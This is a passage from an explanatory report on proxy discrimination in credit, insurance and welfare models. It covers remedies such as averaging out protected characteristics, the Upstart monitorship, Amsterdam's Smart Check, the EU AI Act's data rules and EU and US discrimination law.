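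Auditors can take group membership from official records instead of running a new survey. A 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring used the race that people had reported to the Social Security Administration, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). But people gave that information for another purpose, and a link between government files and loan records could remain after the audit. The agency can address this objection by matching the records itself and releasing only totals.

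Official records are also incomplete. About 26% of the North Carolina voters in Dong and colleagues' data had not reported their race, and people who don't register to vote are missing altogether. Records can arrive late too. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that health disparities calculated before all the race data had come in had errors that varied in size and direction, and that imputation did not reliably correct these errors.

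Encrypted computation allows an audit in which nobody sees an individual's answer. In one simple version, a group member counts as 1 and everyone else as 0. The applicant's phone splits this value into two random numbers that add up to it when only the last three digits of the sum are kept. A 1 could become 640 and 361, which add up to 1,001. The lender gets one number and an outside auditor gets the other, and neither can work out the answer from its own number. The lender tells the auditor which applications it approved, and each adds up its own numbers for those applications. The last three digits of their combined total give the number of group members approved, provided there are fewer than 1,000.

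The lender and auditor could still cheat by pooling their numbers, though this is less likely if the auditor is independent. Someone could also learn an applicant's group by comparing the totals before and after that applicant is added. Withholding totals for small groups, or adding a little random noise to them, protects against this. In 2018 Chen and colleagues cited the lack of secure protocols for such audits as a reason for relying on imputation. Better protocols would protect the answers people give, but an applicant who doesn't trust the lender can still decline to answer.

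## Removing or adjusting proxies

A developer who finds a proxy can delete it, adjust it, or change how the model is trained or chosen. Each of these remedies requires data on group membership at some stage, if only to check that it worked, but the model can score an applicant without data on that applicant's group.

| Remedy | When the developer needs group data | What changes | Cost in accuracy |
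|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | To find the proxy | The model loses the feature | Everything that only this feature contributed |
| Averaging out | In training | How much each feature counts | Only what the features contributed by revealing group membership |
| Feature adjuster | To train the adjuster | The feature's values | Part of what the feature contributed |
| Adversarial training | In training | The model's scores | Rises with the penalty for revealing group membership |
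| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | To compare finished models | Which model the developer uses | As much as the developer will accept |

### Deleting the proxy

According to Sharma, a feature that fails a proxy review is usually deleted. Deletion takes little effort and is easy to explain to a regulator, but the remaining features often reproduce the proxy.

Suppose the lender in the north-south city example also knows which of two bank branches each applicant uses. In both groups, 90% of people use the branch in their own part of the city. If the lender deletes area and trains the model on branch instead, the model predicts an 82.6% chance of repayment for customers of the northern branch and 87.4% for customers of the southern one. With the same 85% cut-off, the lender approves 74% of group A and 26% of group B. Deleting area raises the impact ratio only from 0.25 to 0.35.

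The lender could delete branch as well, but other features may carry the same information, as they did in Yeom and colleagues' crime model.

Deleting a proxy also discards legitimate information. If living in the south raised repayment by 3 points within each group, deleting region would remove that difference from the lender's predictions, along with the 6 points that come from group membership.

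### Averaging out the protected characteristic

Pope and Sydnor, whose coefficient-shift test detects proxies, also proposed a way to keep a contentious feature and remove only its proxy effect. It has three steps:

1. Train the model with the protected characteristic as an input, alongside the other features.
2. For each new applicant, calculate what the model would predict if the applicant belonged to each group in turn.
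3. Average these predictions, using the same weights for every applicant, such as each group's share of the population.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, put essentially the same procedure on a firmer mathematical footing. Their price for a person with features x is

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

where μ(x, d) is the expected cost of someone with those features in group d, P(d) is the group's share of all customers, and the sum runs over the groups. A model that never sees the protected characteristic also averages over the groups, but it implicitly replaces P(d) with P(d | x), the group's share among people with the same features. That is how the proxy gets in.

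In the invented city, a model that includes group membership predicts 90% for any applicant treated as a member of A and 80% if the same applicant is treated as a member of B. The groups are equal in size, so averaging the two predictions gives every applicant 85%, wherever they live. The model trained on area alone predicted 82% in the north because it gave A a weight of 20% there and B a weight of 80%. If living in the south raised repayment by 3 points within each group, the averaged predictions for north and south would differ by 3 points.

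With a cut-off of 85%, the lender now approves all 2,000 people instead of only the 1,000 southerners, but the share of borrowers who repay falls from 88% to 85%.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up health insurance data, in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers.

| Claims per policy | Women | Men | Ignoring sex | Averaging out sex |
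|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores sex charges smokers extra partly because most of them are women. Averaging out sex shrinks the difference between smokers and non-smokers from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was due to sex.

The new prices would cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. The insurer can correct this by changing the weights, in this case by counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of the actual 44.8%.

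The method needs data on every combination of features and group. If the features include type of school, and one type is a girls' college, there are no men at that type from which to estimate μ. The insurer could give women all the weight, but that fails if there is also a boys' college. In that case, it has to drop the feature or assume that sex has the same effect whatever the school. Groups with few records cause a milder version of this problem, because poor estimates for them affect everyone's price.

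Averaging out also doesn't necessarily favour the disadvantaged group. If women in the example smoked less than men, a model that ignored sex would understate the risk of smoking, and the correction would make prices depend more on smoking. It doesn't equalise outcomes either. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), the same researchers give an example in which a price of this kind fails all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups. The correction also applies to estimated costs, not the prices customers pay. Huang and Hooker cite work showing that insurers can undo it when they adjust prices to what customers will tolerate.

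Later papers extend the method. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers a related approach for several protected characteristics at once, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers insurers that hold the characteristic only in a privacy-protected form.

### Why using the characteristic in training troubles lawyers

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that American lending law generally forbids using race or sex as a variable in a credit model. Averaging out uses such a variable in training but not in decisions. A lender can argue that two applicants who differ only in race always get the same score, so the model treats nobody worse because of race. A critic can reply that race determined how much each feature counts. In the invented city, northerners' scores rise from 82%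 to 85%, and southerners' fall from 88% to 85%, only because the lender used data on group membership.

According to Sharma, it is legally unsettled whether developers may use demographic data in this way. In the United States, race-conscious corrections also face constitutional objections. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless list, as one possible reform, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

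Averaging out race is also harder in practice than ignoring it, because the company has to record race. If the company imputes race instead, errors in the estimates will affect the correction.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

A lender can sometimes make a feature less revealing by hand. A 40-year credit history shows that an applicant is fairly old, but if the lender records every history above 20 years as 20, the feature no longer picks out the oldest applicants and still separates new borrowers from experienced ones. Sharma's feature adjuster (November 2026) automates this idea. It is a small model, g, that calculates a correction from an applicant's other features:

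adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

D(adjusted feature, group) + λ × size of the correction

D is the statistic from Sharma's proxy test, the highest share of group members among people in any one region of the feature. The weight λ stops the adjuster from changing the feature more than necessary, so a smaller λ allows larger corrections. Training requires data on group membership. When someone applies for a loan, the adjuster receives only that person's other features, and the lender's model receives those features and the adjusted one.

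Sharma tested this on the 2018 survey of Californian incomes, where education had narrowly failed the proxy test for people of "some other race". This group made up about 12% of the sample, and the threshold was 28%. Deleting education reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table gives results for an adjuster built from a small neural network, but one made of decision trees did about as well.

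| Version of the education feature | Highest share of group members | AUC gained compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept 51% to 89% of the benefit of including education in the model. Adding random noise also made the feature less revealing but destroyed nearly all its value. In simulations with highly predictive proxies, the adjusted features all passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the benefit.

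These are good results, but the adjuster only ensures that no value of the adjusted feature singles out the group by itself. Taken together, the features reveal as much about group membership as they did before, because the correction depends only on the other features. The lender's model also sees those features, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. The experiments measured how much the feature revealed about group membership and how accurate the model was, but not whether the adjuster narrows any gap in decisions.

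### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, also called adversarial debiasing, trains two models together. The first predicts an outcome such as repayment, and the second, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's scores. The developer penalises the first model whenever the adversary is right, so it learns to produce scores that reveal less about group membership. In the invented city, an adversary could correctly predict the group of 80% of applicants from the area-based scores, and a strong enough penalty would push everyone's score towards 85%.

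The penalty applies to any difference in scores between the groups, including one with a legitimate cause. If living in the south itself raised repayment by 3 points, averaging out would keep those points, but training against a strong adversary would remove them because most southerners belong to A. The method is therefore better suited to reducing disparate impact than to removing only a proxy. It also needs a capable adversary.

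### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

A lender can also train many models and choose among them. Models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans, and the lender has two models that each approve 500 applicants. Under either model, 90% of borrowers repay. The first model approves 300 members of A and 200 of B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The second approves 260 and 240, a ratio of 0.92. The models differ mainly in which borderline applicants they accept, and the lender has no business reason to prefer the first.

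Developers search for such a model by varying the features, the training settings or the random seed, discarding models that are too inaccurate, and comparing the gaps in the rest. *The Fair Lending Model*, by Black and colleagues, reports that lenders' searches vary widely.

A smaller gap between groups doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a proxy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, even though gender influenced one and the other relied on features such as income and tax history.

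There is decent evidence that less discriminatory alternatives exist, but there is no reliable figure for how often they do. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), developers can often produce many equally accurate models that differ in their effects on each group. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) cites several studies that found less discriminatory models for fixed populations, but warns that the chosen model may turn out more discriminatory in use.

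Luck is one reason a model chosen for its small measured gap can show a larger one in use. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap is typically off by 2 points, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points, so choosing that model will seem to halve the disparity, but the gap in use will still be 10 points. The lender can avoid this mistake by measuring the chosen model's gap again on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

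The answer also depends on what counts as an alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test in which an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that no such model exists unless the data show otherwise, so it may miss one if the dataset is small. If a lender tolerates a slight loss of accuracy, more models will qualify.

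### The dispute over Upstart's model

The central disagreement in the monitoring of Upstart, the online lending marketplace where Sharma works, was over how much accuracy a lender must give up. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of educational data could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, for the law firm Relman Colfax to examine its model as an independent monitor.

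Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If a college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all other colleges. This keeps the ranking within each type of college but removes the average difference between the types.

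The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that individual features were close proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some features could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor did not find that this explained most of their predictive value in the model. Upstart agreed to cap more of its time-related features. The test could not detect proxies that the model builds internally by combining features, so the monitor could not rule them out.

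Black applicants, however, had lower approval rates, and the gap was large enough to trigger a search for alternative models. The monitor searched by varying the model's settings and combinations of features. It would not recommend a model that was meaningfully less accurate, created or worsened a significant disparity for another protected group, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group. It found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

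The monitor and Upstart disagreed about what "meaningfully less accurate" means. Suppose the existing model is right for 80% of applicants, with a margin of error of 1 point, and the alternative is right for 79.5%. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79.5% lies between 79% and 81%, a range it called the Uncertainty Interval. Upstart instead measured the difference between the models. Both models are tested on the same applicants, so the difference can be estimated more precisely than either model's accuracy. If the difference is 0.5 points with a margin of error of 0.2, the alternative is less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

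Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the models differ, but the legal question is whether the alternative would serve the business about as well. Upstart said it would not, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor pointed out that some lenders accept a less accurate alternative if the difference is too small to make them rebuild a model in other circumstances. It also found that a potential alternative was essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default. Their accuracy differed when they also had to predict early repayment.

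Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But developers tune the original model to score as well as possible on a chosen measure, so alternatives usually score slightly worse. A lender that accepts no loss in score will rarely adopt an alternative, and its search risks becoming "window-dressing". A lender could avoid part of this dispute by deciding before the search how much loss it will accept and applying the same limit to every other change to its models.

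The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations and developed a search method based on adversarial training, but planned to use it mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.8, not the 0.9 the monitor recommended. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive says the company's measures are as fair as those the monitor recommended, but the monitor had not verified this. The monitor had also found higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though the differences were below its threshold for practical significance. The executive nevertheless says the monitor confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities".

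### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried both deletion and reweighting on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

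The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn to repeat the investigators' mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city then tested it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Despite the deletions, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

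The choice of measure mattered, as the results for Dutch citizens and others show.

| Result for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

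The city then reweighted the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among people whose applications had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

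In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off would have fixed this, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 women and 98 men, the women's rate would have been 22% higher, but a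 difference of 22 people could be due to chance. The pilot's applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model, but said the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

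In the national Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, Amsterdam lists the model as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was true of the reweighted model before the pilot. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared. The city has gone back to relying on caseworkers, although its analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reported that by June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

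## European rules on training data and proxies

If Amsterdam built Smart Check today, the model would probably count as a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act. That category includes software that helps decide who gets public benefits, scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates, or prices life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Article 10 sets data requirements for the makers of such systems, who do not have to comply before December 2027. European discrimination law already applies to the decisions, whether a person or a model makes them.

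### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 binds providers, which develop a system or have someone else develop it, and then sell it or put it into use under their own name. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, while a city that builds a welfare model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Article 26 gives deployers a narrower duty to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

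The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the wording as amended to 27 July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible ..." for the system's purpose. If a system doesn't learn from data, the rules apply only to the data used to test it.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" modifies "free of errors and complete". Recital 67 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes this clearer by omitting the comma after "possible". A provider can therefore argue that no dataset is free of mistakes, but it can't excuse a shortage of older women by saying it tried hard to recruit them. It can still argue that the data are *sufficiently* representative for the purpose. The recital also applies these standards to labels. The Commission's summary of Article 10 omits "sufficiently" and "to the best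 extent possible" and describes the required data as "representative, and free of errors", but the summary isn't binding.

Article 10 comes closest to two of the four meanings of "representative" that dataset builders use. The data need appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which suggests enough cases from each. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. A hiring tool trained on French applicants may therefore need other data before a Polish employer can use it. The article does not require proportional or equal shares. A provider may also combine datasets to meet the standard, so a hospital with only 200 minority patients could add records from elsewhere. However, Tan and colleagues' work on intensive-care patients found that adding outside records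 can make a model worse for some groups.

Providers must also manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must consider what the data are supposed to measure and represent. For the American health algorithm, that would have meant stating the assumption that cost stands for medical need. Providers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to close them.

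Under Article 10, providers must then examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if a fraud model keeps sending investigators to one district, they will find more fraud there, and their findings may become the next training set. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any biases they identify.

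Article 10 doesn't mention proxies, so a provider would have to find them during the examination for bias. In the invented city with a north and a south, the provider would see from the data that area is related to group membership. Finding out how much a model relies on area usually requires the trained model, and that work fits better under Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights.

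### The missing standards

Article 10 contains no numbers, and the Act leaves it to technical standards to specify how a provider should measure representativeness or bias. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on subjects including the governance and quality of datasets. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they have met the legal requirements it covers.

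According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18284 defines measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness for datasets. A second draft, prEN 18283, covers how to assess and treat bias from the data or the design of the algorithm. It deals with bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, judged by their specifications for the system. If a lender's specification accepts a gap between groups to improve accuracy, the gap may fall outside the standard, though a court could still find it discriminatory.

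Both drafts are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their AI standards, with the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they will skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, critics object that a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weaken the principle of consensus. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of standards bodies, questions whether these bodies can legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights.

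In February 2026 the drafters aimed to send both texts to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still lists both as under development in July. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, shows an English draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. The bias standard will probably miss the target because that draft still has to be finalized.

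The timetable is uncertain. ETUC reports that the enquiry on a related quality management standard closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and without the required level of approval. But by July the standard was on Luxembourg's list of published standards.

### The 2026 amendments

The delays led the EU to postpone the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit, hiring and public benefits, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

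The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own confirmation that standards and other tools were available. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. Article 10 will therefore apply in December 2027 even if providers still have no standard to follow.

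Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell identical copies for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Models that companies retrain every few months could lose the exemption sooner if a change of training data counts as a significant change of design.

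### Sensitive data under Article 4a

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts testing for ethnic bias because it generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can test for sex bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

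The new Article 4a allows an exception for finding and correcting bias. It replaces a similar paragraph in Article 10 and applies already, so that providers can prepare before their duties begin. A provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only as far as this is "strictly necessary", and only under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
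- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- The provider controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
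- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions make audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a provider from giving its ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The duty to delete the data also causes problems, because corrections don't always last. In Amsterdam, the reweighted model looked fair in tests and then showed the opposite bias in the pilot. A provider that had deleted its data after the first correction would have to collect it again to detect the new bias.

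Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's amending regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. These organisations must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they look for must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. For them, Article 4a is a permission and creates no duty to look for bias, whereas providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10.

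The original Act required that the processing be "strictly necessary", but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 required only that it be "necessary". On 20 January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and both the Council and the Parliament restored it.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination

EU discrimination law consists mainly of directives that member states have put into national law. The directives cover sex and racial or ethnic origin at work and in access to goods and services, such as loans, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. Using a proxy for age could therefore break EU rules in a hiring tool but not in a credit model, although national law may go further.

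Whether a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination can decide a case. A decision-maker can defend indirect discrimination by showing that a rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Direct discrimination can rarely be justified, with age as the main exception. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled out the use of sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

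Weerts and colleagues argue that using some proxies is direct discrimination, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A claimant would have to show that the proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, a demanding form of proxy capacity, and that the model used it to the claimant's disadvantage. The proxy must have had a significant influence on the bad outcome, but it need not be the main cause.

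The clearest precedent is *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training centre's selection committee considered a pregnant woman the best candidate, but the centre refused to hire her because its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The Court found direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. The finding held even though most women applying for jobs are not pregnant and the centre would have lost money.

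Weerts and colleagues think the cases generally fit a "but for" test. The applicant in *Dekker* would not have been pregnant but for her sex. Similarly, in a country where same-sex couples can't marry, a credit model that rewards marriage discriminates directly by sexual orientation. On this view, a claim of direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between proxy and characteristic, and a statistical link supports only a claim of indirect discrimination. The invented city's lender would then face only an indirect claim, because 20% of the people in the north belong to group A.

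British courts have used a stricter version, which requires everyone disadvantaged by the criterion to have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council let people of pensionable age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone the policy disadvantaged was a man, so it was directly discriminatory, even though it affected only men aged 60 to 64.

The Court of Justice went further in *WABE* (2021). It held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test, because it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

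The difference could matter for the hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Most people who captain a women's chess club are women, but a man may have coached one, and the tool would mark down his résumé too. That might defeat a claim of direct discrimination under the British test but might not under the approach in *WABE*.

### Postcodes and countries of birth

Postcodes are harder, and the closest case is *CHEZ* (2015). In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company put meters six or seven metres above the ground, supposedly to prevent tampering, but elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

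The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had introduced or kept the policy for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. If so, the policy would be direct discrimination. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that it had no less harmful way to protect the network.

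*CHEZ* doesn't fit the deterministic test well because some of the district's residents were not Roma, which made the district an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity. One way to reconcile the case with the test is to say that the company's reasons mattered rather than the strength of the link between district and ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues treat discrimination for such reasons as a separate form of direct discrimination and point out that the courts have no clear test for it that would work for a machine.

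If a credit model lowers scores in a Roma district only because Roma borrowers there repaid less often in the past, a claimant could argue that the model's reason relates to ethnic origin. The lender could reply that a model has no reasons and that nobody at the company thought about ethnicity. Both sides could cite *CHEZ* in support.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), by contrast, the Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination when a Danish lender asked a man for extra proof of identity because his driving licence gave Bosnia and Herzegovina as his place of birth. He was a Danish citizen, and the lender asked everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries for the same proof. The Court reasoned that ethnic origin "cannot be determined on the basis of a single criterion" and that nobody can presume that a country has only one ethnic origin. It also found that the rule did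 not put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

Country of birth may often reveal more about ethnicity than a postcode does, so the strength of the statistical association does not easily explain the two judgments. Weerts and colleagues met the same problem in the Adult census data. They consider the category "husband" almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because the word refers to sex. They doubt that a court would see the same link between birth in Laos and race, partly because of *Jyske Finans* and partly because the data include so few people born there.

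It is also unclear how many features a court would combine into one proxy. Weerts and colleagues expect judges to accept at least some proxies made of several features, such as attendance at a former boys' school together with age. A proxy with 58 parts, like the one in the American crime model, would be much harder to explain in terms of what would have happened but for someone's race.

A strong proxy is not enough to show discrimination if it was not a reason for the decision. Weerts and colleagues imagine a women-only gym that dismisses an employee for stealing from the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but the gym dismissed her for theft. In a model, the equivalent would be a feature that reveals a protected characteristic but had no significant influence on the person's score.

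### How the AI Act and discrimination law fit together

The AI Act regulates how a provider builds a system, while discrimination law covers how its use affects people. For example, a provider might train a hiring tool on data that satisfy Article 10, and an employer might then use it to reject a woman who has just returned from maternity leave. If the tool lowered her score because her file mentioned the leave, her case would resemble *Dekker*. If it penalised any recent gap in employment, her claim would more likely be for indirect discrimination, and the employer could try to justify the rule. The provider's use of representative data would not be a defence in either case.

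The lender in the invented city would similarly have to justify its gap in approvals, even though its data are fully representative. It could argue that it has a legitimate aim, finding borrowers who repay, but it would struggle to show that using area is necessary, because area does not predict repayment within either group. If living in the south did raise repayment by 3 points, the lender could defend that part of the gap more easily.

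A breach of Article 10 does not prove discrimination either. A provider may fail to examine its data and still, by chance, sell a model that treats everyone equally. Discrimination law also applies to systems too simple for the Act to cover, and the Dutch student grant case showed that even a basic risk profile can disadvantage a group.

Article 4a lets an organisation use ethnic data to correct a model, but it doesn't make every correction lawful. A lender that set a lower cut-off for one ethnic group would be treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, and European law allows such positive action only within limits. Methods that use group data in training but not in decisions are legally safer, though a claimant could still argue that ethnicity influenced the result.

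The Act may help most by producing evidence. Rejected applicants rarely know what was in the training data, and employers may not either. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI market, if they need it for their work. That authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. Claimants could benefit from a record showing that the provider knew about a proxy and left it in. An employer could use a record of a careful search for less harmful alternatives to justify indirect discrimination, but this would rarely help if the model had discriminated directly.

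## American rules on proxies and disparate impact

The United States has no general federal law governing training data as Article 10 does. Someone rejected by a model must rely mainly on discrimination statutes, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s. Since April 2025, the federal agencies that enforce these statutes have been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that covers unintended effects. But Congress has not changed the statutes, and several states have their own rules on proxies.

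### How a disparate impact claim works

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited the requirements anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

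Suppose a warehouse uses software that ranks applicants partly by postcode, because workers from some postcodes have stayed longer. It hires 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.6. A rejected applicant first has to show that a particular practice, in this case the use of the software, caused the disparity. Title VII lets claimants challenge a process as a whole if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which may help them challenge models that combine hundreds of features.

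The employer might then justify the software by proving that people who live far away tend to leave sooner. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. If a model that uses travel time instead of postcode predicts departures equally well and selects 255 white and 225 Black applicants, the ratio rises to 0.88. Applicants rarely have the data to build such a model before a lawsuit.

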